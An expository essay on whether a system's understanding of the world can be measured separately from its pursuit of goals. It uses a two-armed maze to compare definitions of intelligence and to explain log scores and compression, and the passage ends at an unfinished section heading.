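# Measuring a system's understanding of the world separately from its pursuit of goals

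## What would it mean to measure understanding and goal pursuit separately?

People, animals and machines differ in how well they can predict what happens around them and in how consistently they act to bring about particular outcomes. The word "intelligence" is used for both. Some researchers define it as the ability to reach goals, others as the ability to predict and understand the world. Most tests of intelligent behaviour give a single mark for the result, such as whether a rat found the food or a program finished the task. That mark depends on what the system knew, whether it used that knowledge, and whether it made mistakes along the way.

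The difference matters most when something goes wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, the drone is dangerous if its map marks a stretch of highway as the customer's address. The fix depends on whether the goal or the map is wrong. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of how AI systems model their environments, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about engineering: people who don't separate a system's predictions from its objective cannot tell which of them caused a failure.

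### A maze with two arms

In a simple example, an animal or a robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, runs up to the junction and turns left or right. On each trial, the food is in the left arm with probability 0.8 and in the right arm otherwise. Turning left therefore leads to food with probability 0.8 and to an empty dish with probability 0.2, and turning right reverses these probabilities. These four probabilities make up the maze's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action.

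A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to actions it might take. In the maze, the world model is the system's own version of the four numbers, which may be wrong. This definition is broad, and the term has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and programs that produce predictions and actions together.

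A policy is the rule, explicit or not, by which a system picks an action in each situation, such as "always turn left". A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that a system's actions tend to bring about, such as reaching the food. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the system prefers it. If food is worth 1 and an empty dish 0, turning left has an expected utility of 0.8 and turning right 0.2, so left is better. If the animal has eaten until it feels sick, food may be worth −1. Turning left then has an expected utility of −0.8 and turning right −0.2, so staying put, at 0, is better than either. The best policy has changed even though the four numbers in the world model are the same.

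Three characters face the maze. Before every trial, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that the food is on the left, but it never moves. A habitual runner turns left whatever happens. A planner also turns left, but it changes course when someone moves the food and stops running when it no longer wants the food. On ordinary trials, the runner and the planner each find food 80% of the time, while the forecaster finds none. Ranking them by food collected therefore puts the forecaster last, even though its probability is exactly right, and doesn't distinguish the runner from the planner.

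### Three quantities in one result

A single success rate can hide different faults. Consider three more animals that each find the food on 74% of trials. The first has a faulty world model: it wants the food but misremembers which arm is the good one on a tenth of the trials. The second always remembers the good arm but is less goal-directed, because on a fifth of the trials it does not care about the food and turns at random. The third remembers the good arm and wants the food, but it lacks execution skill and stumbles into the wrong arm on a tenth of the trials.

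The quality of a world model depends on how well its predictions match what happens, or would happen. Predictive power, the usual measure, is how much probability a system assigns in advance to what then happens, over a stated set of questions. The choice of questions matters a good deal, because a forecaster who can only say "left, 0.8" has good predictive power on one question but may have no idea what would happen if someone blocked the left arm.

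A low average error can also mislead, because the choice here depends on the predicted difference between the actions. Suppose the food weighs ten grams, so that the left arm yields eight grams on average and the right arm two. A model that predicts 18 and 12 grams is off by ten grams on each arm but still correctly ranks the left arm higher. A model that predicts 4.9 and 5.1 grams is off by only 3.1 grams on each arm but wrongly ranks the right arm higher.

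In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in trained systems. They tested world models from four families on four simulated control tasks and split each model's prediction error into a part common to all the candidate actions and a part that differs between actions. The common part made up most of the error in 14 of the 16 pairings of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 pairings, correcting the action-dependent part ranked the actions better than correcting the common part, even though it left more total error. The remaining pairings were inconclusive, and in a separate study of a fifth model, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. The part of the error that matters for decisions therefore varies from system to system and can't be determined from the total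 error.

Goal-directedness is how fully a system uses its abilities towards a goal, so a weak system can still be highly goal-directed. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) looked for shortfalls in goal-directedness by giving language models a task on its own and then the same task as part of a larger one. Most models estimated the height of a block from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, so they were not fully using an ability they had.

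Psychologists who study animals use a different criterion. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, count an action as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in what the action causes and to changes in how much the consequence is worth. The planner in the maze meets both conditions, and the habitual runner meets neither. On ordinary trials, though, the runner would get a full score for using its abilities, because it collects as much food as anyone who knew the odds could. The two criteria give different results only when the experimenter changes the action's consequence or its worth.

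Execution skill is the ability to carry out a known plan without error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this skill in language models with a task that required no planning and no recall from training. Each model received a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn the experimenters named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first step right. But the best of them, answering without written-out reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

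Failure on a long task is poor evidence that a system lacks knowledge or isn't trying, because small errors add up quickly. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p* to the power *t*. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance drops to one half after about 69 steps; at 99.9%, after about 693. The real models did worse than this calculation predicts, because their accuracy per turn fell as their own earlier errors accumulated in their context. Models that reason at length before answering largely escaped that effect, and the best one tested, a version of GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

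"Capability" is a wider term than any of these. It means what a system can do at full effort, and it includes both knowledge and skill. Neither a world-model score nor a goal-directedness score measures consciousness.

### Concept, measurement and mechanism

Two things can be separate in concept, in measurement or in mechanism, and it is easy to slide from one claim to the next.

Separating understanding from goal pursuit in concept requires only that we can describe a world model without mentioning a goal, and a goal without mentioning a particular world model. Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive and the planner, the part that chooses actions, normative. Many planners can use the same world model, and a world model can also exist without a planner. For example, a program that simulates the weather predicts how the atmosphere will change but has no goal, like the forecaster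 at the maze.

Measuring understanding and goal pursuit separately requires data that can determine each one, as well as a clear concept of the difference. If an observer sees only that an animal keeps turning left, the animal may expect food on the left and want it, or it could equally expect food on the right and want to avoid it. Levine makes the general point that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal. Unreachable goals cause a different problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does makes cheese any more likely, so a measure that compares its behaviour with the best possible pursuit of cheese cannot distinguish pursuit from random wandering.

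Separation in mechanism means that different parts of the system do the two jobs. Successfully measuring understanding and goal pursuit separately does not establish this. Psychologists have long debated a similar inference from dissociations, which are cases where one measured ability changes or fails while another stays the same. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* uses food allergies to argue that this pattern does not show that A and B have separate machinery. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Both foods are still digested by almost entirely the same machinery, and the allergies involve small, peripheral components.

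A double dissociation, in which one score rises between two conditions while another falls, rules out some single-process explanations. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof that the two scores cannot both be increasing functions of a single underlying process, because the rise would mean that the process had grown stronger and the fall that it had grown weaker. But a single process could still produce the result if it raises one score and lowers the other. Habit strength may work this way, since an animal tends to run faster and respond less to changes in the value of the food as a habit sets in. Speed and sensitivity would then dissociate between a novice rat and a well-trained one, even though both depend on habit strength alone. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already warned that single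 processes can mimic both single and double dissociations.

In modern AI systems, one network can learn the joint distribution of actions and observations, as Zhu explains. The network serves as a world model when it predicts what follows from an action, and as a policy when it predicts which action comes next. An evaluator might therefore get two very different scores from the same weights. Whether understanding and goal pursuit can be measured separately is thus a narrower and easier question than whether they are separate things inside the system.

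### Three tests of separate measurement

A score for a system's world model and a score for its goal-directedness measure two different things if they meet three conditions. Researchers can compute each score without assuming the other, each score can change while the other stays fixed, and each helps predict the system's behaviour in new settings.

The forecaster's score in the maze is easy to compute independently of any goal, because it depends only on the stated probability and the arm where the food turned up. Some common ways of judging world models lack this independence. Chu and colleagues carefully separate the model from the planner, but they define a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables. *World Models* (2026), another survey, lists usefulness for decisions among the properties that distinguish a world model from an ordinary predictor. A score based on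 decisions changes whenever the goal changes. For example, knowing which arm is warmer is very useful to an animal that wants warmth but useless to one that wants food.

Understanding is hard to measure separately from goal pursuit partly because the notion of ability can itself involve trying. *Just aware enough* (2026) uses a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". An examiner who tests knowledge by asking questions must therefore assume that the system is trying to answer them. If it isn't, it may get a low score because it is reluctant to answer, even if it has the knowledge.

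Experimental psychology has a precise form of the requirement that each score can change alone. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001) requires two manipulations, one that affects only the first process and one that affects only the second. For the planner, watching someone move the food should change its forecast but not its appetite, while being fed until it is full should change its appetite but leave the forecast at 0.8.

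Such a manipulation can fail without the experimenter noticing. In several experiments on habit, people pressed keys to earn snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were full, and then could press again. The experimenters interpreted continued pressing as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version with 107 students in which money replaced food and the devalued outcome meant a loss. Habit-like pressing dropped sharply, and what remained was more common among students for whom the devaluation had worked badly. The earlier experimenters had probably mistaken pursuit of an unchanged goal for habit. An experimenter who wants to change only one quantity needs to check separately, for each individual, that it changed.

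Testing predictions in new settings guards against scores that merely redescribe the trials they came from. Suppose the animal at the maze sees someone put the food in the right arm. An observer can use the animal's world model to infer where it now expects food, and its goal-directedness to infer whether it will act on that expectation. The observer needs both to predict that the planner will turn right and the habitual runner left.

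*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of this form for language models. It distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are a model's systematic tendencies, such as risk aversion or a readiness to answer questions beyond its knowledge. In the paper's statistical model, more capability never hurts, but a propensity helps only within a range. For example, both too little and too much caution lose money. The researchers used prompts to shift the propensities of six model families in either direction, then estimated the resulting propensities on one benchmark. These estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either did alone.

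This is encouraging evidence that two kinds of score can each add information the other lacks. It is indirect evidence about goal-directedness, because risk aversion is about how a system tends to choose, and we can infer little from it about how fully the system uses its abilities. The measured quantity also has to matter in the new setting. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method to more traits, notes that many capabilities and propensities are irrelevant to any given task. If a score doesn't predict behaviour on a task where the quantity is irrelevant, that is not evidence against the score.

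## Is intelligence the ability to reach goals or the ability to predict?

In the maze example, the forecaster gives the right odds but never gets the food, the habitual runner gets the food but can't give any odds, and the planner does both. Two researchers can agree on these facts and still disagree about which of the three is intelligent, because one uses the word to mean reaching goals and the other uses it to mean predicting well.

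### Success across many environments

The best-known definition in terms of success comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. For *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common ground. Most of these described an individual in an environment that it does not fully know, and many mentioned success or profit of some kind. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

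Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The formula represents the agent as a policy, π, which gives the probability of each next action for every history of what the agent has seen, done and earned. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each next observation and reward after such a history. The reward, a number between 0 and 1, represents the goal, and whoever specifies the environment decides what earns reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the formula covers only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight with each extra bit, so simpler environments count more. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and the sum, Υ, is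 the agent's "universal intelligence".

A simplified example with two environments shows how the sum works. Suppose a three-bit program describes a single run in the ordinary maze, with food worth 1, and a five-bit program describes a maze in which the agent first sees someone put the food in the right arm. (Real programs would be far longer.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The habitual runner has an expected reward of 0.8 in the ordinary maze and 0 in the other, for a total of 0.1. The planner has expected rewards of 0.8 and 1, for a total of about 0.131. The forecaster never moves, so its total is 0.

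Breadth matters a great deal in the full sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it only plays chess, which is one fairly complex environment among countless others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts using Solomonoff's universal method and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest.

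No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Changing the machine that runs the programs can also change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) interprets the formula as a measure of decision-making performance and rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify the weights.

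A bigger problem with using V to measure understanding separately from goal pursuit is that V counts reward whatever its cause. The three animals that found the food on 74% of trials for three different reasons would all get a V of 0.74. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, so an agent there can get the highest score with no idea what it will see next. An animal that stays put because it has eaten until it feels sick scores as badly as one that doesn't know where the food is, since the environment sets the value of the food.

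They knew they were leaving out agents that might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but they wrote that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They also complained that tests of sequence prediction alone reward an "insightful spectator", when success in the real world takes more than prediction.

But a spectator's insight is observable if the spectator reports it. Anyone can compare the forecaster's 0.8 with where the food turns up. The formula also counts prediction towards Υ, but only in environments that reward it. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess has no effect on the coins, so the player only has to predict. If we add to the toy sum a three-bit environment that gives a reward of 1 for naming the arm with the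 food, the forecaster earns 0.1 by naming the left arm, as much as the runner earns by running.

### Skill and the speed of learning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, whatever the ends are. This definition doesn't fix a reward in advance, so an animal that has lost its appetite can still be intelligent. But it combines prediction and planning into one quantity. A traveller with a perfect map who is very bad at planning routes may do no better than an excellent planner with an old map, and a single score for means-ends skill wouldn't tell them apart.

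François Chollet, an AI researcher, shifted attention from what a system can do to how efficiently it learns. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, give his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and priors (what it has to start with) into new skills. Stored knowledge does not count as intelligence in itself under this definition. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other a million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal.

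In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, the philosopher Joseph Chen (2026) argues that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, and that his definition would make children more intelligent than adults. The first claim doesn't fit the definition well, since a learner with unlimited experience would have no reason to use it efficiently. The point about children is fair, but some people would accept that they are more intelligent.

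Chollet's definition has a different difficulty with goals. Skill is usually measured by success at a task, so a measure of how fast skill grows also depends on everything else that affects success, including motivation. A rat that learned the maze in two trials but wasn't hungry would look like a slow learner. Legg and Hutter mention a similar problem in tests of animals, which cannot take instructions and must work out the task from the rewards. A low score may mean that the animal cannot solve the task or that it hasn't yet discovered what the task is.

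The blog post *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* proposes calling the ability to achieve goals "competence" and reserving "intelligence" for the process by which an agent creates and improves its models. It gives the example of an agent that loses its legs, which can reach fewer goals in most environments although its thinking is the same as before. The post also notes that a company can do many things that no individual can, but it has more hands as well, so we shouldn't attribute the whole difference to intelligence.

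### The clever person with a weak will

A comment under the post raises another objection, this one to Bostrom. People with akrasia, or weakness of will, know what would serve their aims but don't do it. They are instrumentally irrational, yet their friends may rightly consider them highly intelligent.

One environment in *Universal Intelligence* shows how the objection applies to a formula. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest, which gives a small reward immediately, or climb, which gives no reward until it slides down on the next turn. Resting for the first two turns gives 1/32 and then 1/64, or 3/64 in total. Climbing and then sliding gives 1/4, more than five times as much. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom and receives the same V as an agent that works out both totals correctly but still doesn't climb.

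One reply is that the second agent must prefer resting, so it is reaching its goal and the reward is a wrong description of what it wants. That may be true of some people who seem weak-willed, but this reply gives up the fixed reward that the formula depends on. Another reply is that the formula covers many environments, and weakness of will does the most harm in those where the benefits come late. A clever person who can't save money may therefore still do well on average. But each failure still lowers the total, and the objection is that it shouldn't lower the person's intelligence at all.

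Bostrom's wording works better because a person can have a skill without using it. But that wording no longer defines intelligence as reaching goals, and an examiner has to find conditions in which the person will use the skill.

The objection is a good reason to leave the pursuit of goals out of intelligence, but not to leave out planning, since the agent at the foot of the slide had worked out the better plan. People often plan for goals they don't share, as a travel agent does when arranging a holiday she would hate. A definition of intelligence could therefore include knowledge and planning but not the will to act, which would place it between "intelligence is prediction" and "intelligence is success".

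### Prediction as the core of intelligence

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to neuroscience, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that prediction is the main function of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that prediction, not behaviour, is the proof of intelligence. Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University developed the idea more carefully in 2022. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) summarises their account, which divides accuracy into trueness (how well a prediction matches the world) and precision (how specific it is). "There is food somewhere in the maze" is true but imprecise, while "the food is in the left arm" is precise but will be false on a fifth of the trials. In this account, general intelligence is the capacity to abstract, recognise patterns and carry predictions over from one context to another.

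Defining intelligence as the ability to predict is attractive for measurement because an examiner can score predictions, for example with the log score, without deciding what the system wants. The forecaster and the person with a weak will both do well by this measure.

Chen thinks that defining intelligence as the ability to predict is too broad. It would count a weather-forecasting program as intelligent, which most people wouldn't. It would also count two people who both foresee rain as equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella. Requiring breadth helps exclude the weather program, just as it helped Legg and Hutter exclude Deep Blue, because the program predicts only the weather. The umbrella case is the same as the weak-will case, but Chen judges it the opposite way. Someone who thinks that a clever person with no willpower is still clever should say the same of the person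 without an umbrella, who may not mind getting wet.

Tjøstheim and Stephens have since included action in their account. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, in which an organism anticipates what will happen and acts to keep itself in conditions it can survive. They work within predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly tries to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations, either by revising the predictions or by changing the world. For example, when the body is colder than the temperature it maintains, it shivers until it warms to that temperature.

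The 2025 summary adds that prediction alone is not enough, and uses crows as an example. A crow hides food so that other crows won't steal it. If the crow moves from a forest to a riverbed, its old method fails because there are no leaves to hide food under, and it has to work out how to use straws and riverbanks instead. The summary calls this re-concretisation, which means fitting an abstract idea to a new concrete setting.

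This view describes animals well, but it makes the accuracy of a prediction depend on its usefulness for action. An examiner therefore cannot assess what the crow knows without first deciding what it wants.

Levine describes an account from theoretical neuroscience that treats action as a kind of prediction. It defines a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes, so updating beliefs and choosing actions both become ways of reducing quantities built from surprise. The mathematics still represents the world model and the goal distribution separately.

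### Definitions that include both

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have very different insides, but both turn another form of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts company prices and the chess program Stockfish steers a game towards checkmate, though neither resembles a brain.

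Unlike prediction, steering involves a free choice of destination. Skilled predictors with the same information tend to converge because they are all predicting one world, whereas skilled generals on opposite sides of a war pursue different outcomes. So we need to know where someone was trying to go to judge how well they steered. If Alice hates pineapple and ends up with a pineapple pizza, she has steered badly, but if Bob loves pineapple and ends up with the same pizza, he has steered well.

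Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In their rough statement, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources by its own standards or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. The original theorem starts from gambles with known probabilities and derives only the utilities. Later results, such as Leonard Savage's, derive the beliefs as well. These theorems concern how we can describe an agent's choices. They do not show that the agent has one part for beliefs and another for preferences, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that real AI systems are not so neatly divided.

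*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who founded the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, and colleagues treat intelligence as only one part of agency. They define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and name three pillars of it: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. An agent that loses its legs loses affordances but keeps its intelligence, and one with a weak will has little goal-directedness. A forecaster can be very intelligent without being an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the resulting design, Scientist AI, which separates prediction from the pursuit of outcomes.

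Chen, by contrast, includes both abilities in a single definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, under which intelligence means forecasting correctly and gaining something from the forecast. Chen calls the second ability gainability and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how valuable their results would be. Suppose two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until prices fall, while the other reserves oil presses early and makes a fortune renting them out. Their predictions were equally good, but by Chen's definition the second person is more intelligent.

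The benefit has to come from the prediction, so benefits from luck or habit don't count. This improves on counting rewards alone because, in principle, it distinguishes the planner from the habitual runner even on ordinary trials. In practice, an examiner would need evidence that the prediction caused the action. They would also need to know what the subject values, since Chen allows people to benefit by helping their family or country at their own expense.

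### Does prediction alone satisfy any standard definition?

Ma and Narayanan assert that prediction by itself meets none of five definitions of intelligence: Legg and Hutter's, Chollet's and three from psychology. Of the psychologists, David Wechsler (1958) required people to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with their environment. Ulric Neisser and colleagues (1996) included adapting, learning, reasoning and overcoming obstacles, and Linda Gottfredson (1997) a general capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. Ma and Narayanan argue that a system would meet all five definitions if it had motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience.

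They give no separate argument for that last claim, and it doesn't follow from the rest, because four properties can be enough for intelligence without each being necessary.

A defender of prediction can concede some of the five cases without weakening their position much. Wechsler's definition mentions purposeful action, and Legg and Hutter's mentions goals, so a system that only predicts fails both by their wording. This shows only that these definitions differ from the defender's. Chollet's definition is harder for Ma and Narayanan to use against the defender, because forecasting is a skill, and a system that learned to forecast in unfamiliar fields from a handful of examples would seem to fit the wording. They hold that such learning needs motivation because the learner has to tell better states from worse, but a forecaster can already do this by the size of its errors.

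Ma and Narayanan also use "prediction" in two senses. In the main text, it means continuing a signal, as a language model continues a text, and they say that statistics alone are enough for this. In the appendix with the five definitions, they describe the same property as the ability to predict future states from action. A system with that ability already has much of what they list separately as an understanding of causality. So the claim is most plausible for a system that only continues signals, and much less plausible for one whose world model covers what would happen if it or someone else acted differently.

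### Three characters, eight definitions

The table applies the definitions to the maze. It assumes that the planner knows the odds as well as the forecaster does.

| Definition of intelligence | Forecaster | Habitual runner | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across environments | Last, unless an environment pays for forecasts | Second | First |
| Bostrom: skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Credit for prediction only | Little or none | First |
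| Chollet: efficiency in gaining skills | Unknown until the odds change | Poor, since it never adjusts | Probably first |
| Tjøstheim and Stephens: accurate prediction | Joint first on where the food is | Last | Joint first, and ahead on the effects of its actions |
| Poth and colleagues: control through prediction | Predicts but controls nothing | In control only while the maze stays the same | First |
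| Yudkowsky and Soares: prediction and steering | High and none | None and narrow | High on both |
| Bengio and colleagues: one pillar of agency | Can equal the planner | Acts, with little intelligence | Intelligent, and also an agent |
| Chen: prediction and benefit from it | No benefit | Benefit without prediction | First |

The planner ranks first or ties for first under nearly every definition, but the definitions disagree about the forecaster and the runner. Legg and Hutter's formula puts the runner ahead, a pure prediction score puts the forecaster ahead, Chen's definition excludes both, and Yudkowsky and Soares's gives two scores and no rule for combining them. Tests on systems that both know a lot and pursue goals well are therefore little help in choosing between the definitions.

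If the planner eats until it feels sick and then stays put, its reward in Legg and Hutter's sense drops to zero and the runner overtakes it, even though the planner's forecast is still 0.8.

### What kind of dispute is this?

Everyone in the table could accept the same facts about the maze, so those facts can't settle who is right. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met a similar problem when he tried to define probability. He described the task as explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one for use in science. He thought we can ask whether one explication is more satisfactory than another, but that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is correct.

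Chen applies Carnap's four criteria for a good explication to the rival definitions. An explication should be similar enough to the everyday concept to replace it in most cases. It should also be exact, fruitful and as simple as the other three criteria allow. A fruitful concept helps scientists state general laws, and an explication can depart from the everyday concept to become more fruitful. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excluded whales because it helped them state more laws.

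Neither definition is clearly more similar to the everyday concept of intelligence. Counting only success makes a clever person with a weak will less intelligent, and counting only prediction makes some very dull machines intelligent. On exactness, Legg and Hutter's formula is precise but impossible to compute, while a prediction score is precise once someone has fixed the list of questions. Chen's own definition is less exact, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit. In Chen's example, an animal licking its wound looks intelligent to an observer who thinks licking helps healing and foolish to one who expects an infection. Chen replies that the everyday concept is partly subjective too, which supports the definition's similarity to that concept but doesn't make it more exact.

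Chen concludes that the most satisfactory definition of intelligence overall is the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions. Chen notes that in everyday talk, "She is more intelligent than you" may mean that she foresees a dust explosion that you don't, or that she profits more from an olive harvest that you both foresaw. Chen takes this split as support for combining the two abilities, but Carnap's treatment of probability, which Chen also recounts, suggests having a separate concept for each. Carnap found that people used "probability" for both the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. No broader concept covered both, so he kept them apart and numbered them.

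Chen's proposed test produces two numbers. A household robot and a person would each say when to hang out the laundry and when to bring it in. The examiner would check those predictions against the simulated weather, then measure how wet the clothes were at the end. An older definition by J. A. Horst, which Legg and Hutter include in their survey, similarly separates "native" intelligence, which lies in a system's information content, from "performance" intelligence, which lies in its success at goals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't object if others define "intelligence" differently elsewhere.

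The choice isn't purely verbal, though, because how useful each definition is depends on facts about the world. If good predictors were almost always good at reaching goals, a single score for both abilities would lose little information and be easier to use. In people, related abilities seem to be only moderately correlated. A meta-analysis that Chen cites found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ and complex problem-solving, which psychologists often test by having people manage a small simulated world. One score therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. This is only a rough guide to how prediction and reaching goals are related in people, since IQ tests measure more than prediction and measurement error in either test weakens the correlation. It doesn't apply to machines, because an engineer can build an excellent forecaster and give it no way to act.

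## How can predictions be scored without naming a goal?

An engineer can score a forecaster without knowing its goals, by recording the probabilities it gives and comparing them with what happens. This requires a rule for turning probabilities and outcomes into a score, and the most obvious rule fails.

### Why use a logarithm?

Scoring a forecaster by the probability it gave to what happened rewards overconfidence. In the maze, the food is on the left in 8 trials out of 10. A forecaster that always says 0.8 for "left" scores 0.8 on those eight trials and 0.2 on the other two, an average of 0.68. One that always says 1 scores 1 on eight trials and 0 on two, an average of 0.8. As the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It points out, an AI system trained on this rule would learn to put 100% on the outcome it finds likeliest every time.

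The log score removes the incentive to exaggerate. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and every other score is negative.

| Probability stated for "left" | Score if the food is on the left | Score if it is on the right | Average over many trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
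| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

To see that honesty is always best, let *p* be the true probability of an event and *q* the stated one. The average score is

S(q) = p × log₂ q + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is proportional to *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). It is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the average peaks at *q* = *p*.

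The table also shows that a forecaster who says 0.99 does worse than one who knows nothing and says 0.5, even though "left" is the right guess on most trials. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) treats this as a weakness of perplexity, a measure that ranks models in the same order as the average log score. A model that becomes more confident has to become correspondingly more accurate, or it will score worse than a less accurate one. For example, a forecaster who says 0.7 and is right 70% of the time averages −0.88, which beats the one who says 0.99 and is right 80% of the time. Whether this is a weakness depends on the use. Someone who only has to pick an arm should prefer the forecaster who says 0.99, but someone deciding how much to bet could lose everything by trusting that number.

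Under some other scores, too, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probabilities it believes. One is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome. But only the logarithm also gives the same total however an examiner divides up the questions. Suppose the food may be cheese or seed, and a forecaster gives 0.8 to "left" and 0.5 to "cheese" in either arm. If the food is cheese on the left, the two answers score −0.32 and −1. Asked a single question with four possible answers, the forecaster would have given 0.4 to "cheese on the left", which scores −1.32, the same total. The totals match because probabilities multiply and logarithms turn products into sums. The Brier penalties differ, at 0.58 for the two questions and 0.54 for the combined one.

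The argument for honesty assumes that the forecaster wants a high average score. A contestant who gets a prize only for coming first may do better by exaggerating, because a bold forecast that turns out right can outscore all the careful ones. As with any test that relies on questions, the examiner still depends on the forecaster's willingness to answer well.

### Prediction and compression

A log score also measures how many bits it takes to record an outcome. In the best code, an outcome with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, because more common outcomes get shorter names. A code based on an honest forecaster's probabilities could therefore store the results of 1,000 trials in the maze in about 722 bits. Without compression, using one bit per trial for left or right, the results take 1,000 bits. A code designed around the probability of 0.99 takes about 1,340.

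Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that arithmetic coding compresses long sequences to within a couple of bits of the theoretical length. Anyone with the same predictor can then recover the original data exactly.

A program that had memorised the data could "compress" it to almost nothing, though, if its own size weren't counted. The Large Text Compression Benchmark therefore adds the size of the decoding program to that of the compressed file. Under this rule, *tufazip* (He, 2026) reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes, or about 0.84 bits per original byte. That total includes the network's starting weights. The final weights don't have to be stored, because the network learns as it works through the file and the decoder repeats the same learning.

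Developers train language models on the log score. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, and averages this over all the tokens. The result is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, which is the log score with the sign reversed, in units of about 1.44 bits. Reducing the loss also reduces the number of bits needed to store the text.

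### A predictor for every computable world

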